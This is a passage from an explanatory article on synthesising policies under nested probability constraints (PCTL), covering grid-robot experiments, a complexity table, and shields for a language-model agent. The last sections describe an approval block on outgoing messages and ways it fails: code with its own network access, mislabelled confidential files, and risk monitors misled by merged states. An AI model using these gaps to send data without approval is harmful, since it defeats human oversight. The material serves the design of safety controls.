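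Mixing policies also becomes less useful. With several plain avoidance limits, tossing a coin to choose between two policies gives the corresponding average of their success probabilities, which is why a linear program can solve that problem. But if the drone flies on in the squall with probability q and otherwise lands, the squall is hot when q is above 0.2. From the squall, the drone's probability of never entering a hot state is 1 − q/2 for q up to 0.2 and zero above that. Because of such jumps, the set of achievable combinations of success probabilities need not be convex.

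### Two small grids

Ohlmann and colleagues tested the algorithm on a robot that crosses a slippery floor. The robot starts at one end of a grid and has to reach a goal at the other without sliding off an unsafe edge. A wall runs down the middle. To the right of it, the floor is moderately slippery everywhere, while on the left it becomes very slippery near the edge. The specification was

P≥p(G P≥0.6(¬danger W goal)),

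and the algorithm looked for the highest achievable p. The robot should therefore rarely enter a state from which its chance of avoiding danger is below 60%. (As with any weak until, the robot does not strictly have to reach the goal.)

On the first 7 × 7 grid, the robot's best policy is to take the right-hand corridor and try to stay in the fifth column. The robot is more likely overall to reach an unsafe edge there than in the left-hand corridor, but less likely to enter a high-risk state. The trade-off between crashes and near misses therefore also arises in a model that was not built around two hand-picked plans.

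The second grid measures 9 × 10 and has a hole in the wall. Under the best policy, the robot follows the right side of the wall, or heads for that side after a slip. If it is too far to the left and the wall blocks its way, it follows the left side instead. The achievable combinations on this grid did not form a convex set, so the researchers plotted the results as separate steps. Connecting them with lines would have included combinations that no policy achieves.

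The two grids have 49 and 90 cells, while the Pac-Man model for plain avoidance has more than 100,000 states. Ohlmann and colleagues give no running times for these experiments, and they had no earlier algorithm to compare theirs with. The experiments show that the method works on small problems but provide little evidence about how far it scales. A likely obstacle is the number of combinations per state, which may be infinite because the agent can mix actions in any proportion. A practical program has to use a finite selection of them.

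### How hard is the general problem?

The difficulty of synthesis depends on the specification and on which policies the designer accepts. A policy with neither memory nor randomness just assigns one action to each state, so there are only finitely many to try. With memory, there are infinitely many. The table gives the state of knowledge as Ohlmann and colleagues describe it in their 2025 paper:

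| Specification | Policies allowed | Difficulty of synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Several avoidance limits | memory and randomness | polynomial time |
| Several limits on reaching a target | memory and randomness | polynomial time |
| Continuing PCTL | memory and randomness | their algorithm succeeds if the thresholds leave some slack |
| Safe PCTL | memory and randomness | open |
| Co-safe PCTL | memory and randomness | solvable, in at most triply exponential time |
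| PCTL with time windows | memory and randomness | undecidable |
| PCTL with sums of probabilities | memory and randomness | undecidable |
| PCTL | neither | NP-complete |

Safe PCTL adds "or", "next" and the unrestricted weak until back to continuing PCTL. Any violation of a safe PCTL formula shows after finitely many steps. Co-safe PCTL is the counterpart in which satisfaction always shows after finitely many steps. The paper is inconsistent about synthesis for full PCTL with memory and randomness. The introduction calls it undecidable, but the summary of results lists it as unknown.

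The problem goes from solvable in polynomial time to open as soon as one probability bound may appear inside another without further restrictions. The undecidable cases are close to formulas that a designer might want. For example, the rule that a cart must always have at least a 95% chance of avoiding a collision over the next 30 steps is a nested formula with a time window. The problem may still be easy for a particular rule and model.

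Restricting the agent to policies without memory or randomness makes the problem decidable, but it can eliminate every acceptable policy. For example, it excludes the cart's policy of tossing a weighted coin to choose between two corridors. The search can also be slow, since two actions in each of 100 states give 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰.

### Rules for a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model, which reads files and sends messages through software tools, has no transition probabilities that a designer could look up. Some specifications don't need any. Suppose a company requires that once the agent has read a confidential file, it must not send a message outside the company until a person approves:

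G (read_confidential → (¬send W approved)).

An automaton for this rule only has to record whether the agent is waiting for approval. A program between the agent and its tools can track this and block "send" until approval arrives. The agent can always ask for approval or do nothing, so the block never leaves it without a permitted action. The rule then holds with probability 1, whatever the language model outputs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that when the required probability is 1, their shield is almost the same as a 2018 design for requirements without probabilities.

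This guarantee holds only if every outgoing message passes through the program and the labels are right. The first condition fails if the agent can also run code with its own network connection. As for the labels, "send" is easy to recognize from the name of the tool. "Confidential" is reliable if it comes from the file's access settings, but less so if another language model guesses it from the text. If the model misses 2% of confidential files, the agent can read those files and then send messages without anyone's approval.

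### When someone has chosen the states

A company may also want to limit a risk that no simple block can remove, such as the chance that an ordinary message reveals something private. It could record the agent doing many tasks, sort the situations into a few states, and estimate how often the agent moves from one state to another. This gives a Markov chain, to which the usual calculations apply. But someone has to choose the states, and that choice may group together situations that carry different risks.

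Suppose the agent reads a public file in half of its tasks and a confidential file in the other half, then writes a draft and sends it. After a confidential file, 20% of the messages leak something private. After a public file, none do. If the designer uses a single state, "draft ready", for both kinds of task, 10% of all drafts lead to a leak, and the learned chain gives these risks:

| State | Risk in the learned chain | True risk |
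|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 10% | 10% |
| Public file read | 10% | 0% |
| Confidential file read | 10% | 20% |
| Draft ready | 10% | 0% or 20%, depending on the file |

The chain gives the correct total risk at the start because, with enough data, it reproduces the average number of times that the agent makes each transition, including the transitions into "leaked". The total is correct no matter how crudely the designer merges the other states, as long as every task ends and no state combines leaks with safe outcomes. A bound on the chain's total risk therefore also holds for the real agent, provided that the agent and its mix of tasks stay the same.

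The risks along the way can differ between the model and the agent. In this example, a monitor that stops the agent whenever the estimated risk exceeds 15% would never act, although the true risk after a confidential file is 20%. With a 5% threshold, it would stop every task, including the harmless ones. Nested formulas have the same problem, as in the drone example, where the modeller left out the weather.

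A shield that changes the agent's behaviour can also invalidate the total. Suppose the shield blocks the public files for some unrelated reason, and the agent uses confidential ones instead. The chain still predicts leaks in 10% of tasks, but they now occur in 20%. The proofs for both the allowance shield and RECREG assume that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The "draft ready" state breaks this assumption, because the chance of a leak also depends on which file the agent read earlier.

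The designer can fix this by adding one bit of memory that records whether the agent has read a confidential file, which makes the chain exact. The designer can tell from the logs that the bit is missing, because leaks after "draft ready" are far more common in tasks with a confidential file. But if the risk depends on something nobody logged, such as the tone of the user's request, this test can't detect it, and the chain may look consistent and still be wrong.

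The estimated probabilities describe the agent's behavior as well as its surroundings. A new version of the language model may write different drafts from the same files, so the company would need to collect new logs before relying on the chain again. The approval rule would still hold in the meantime, because the program that blocks the message works the same way with any model.
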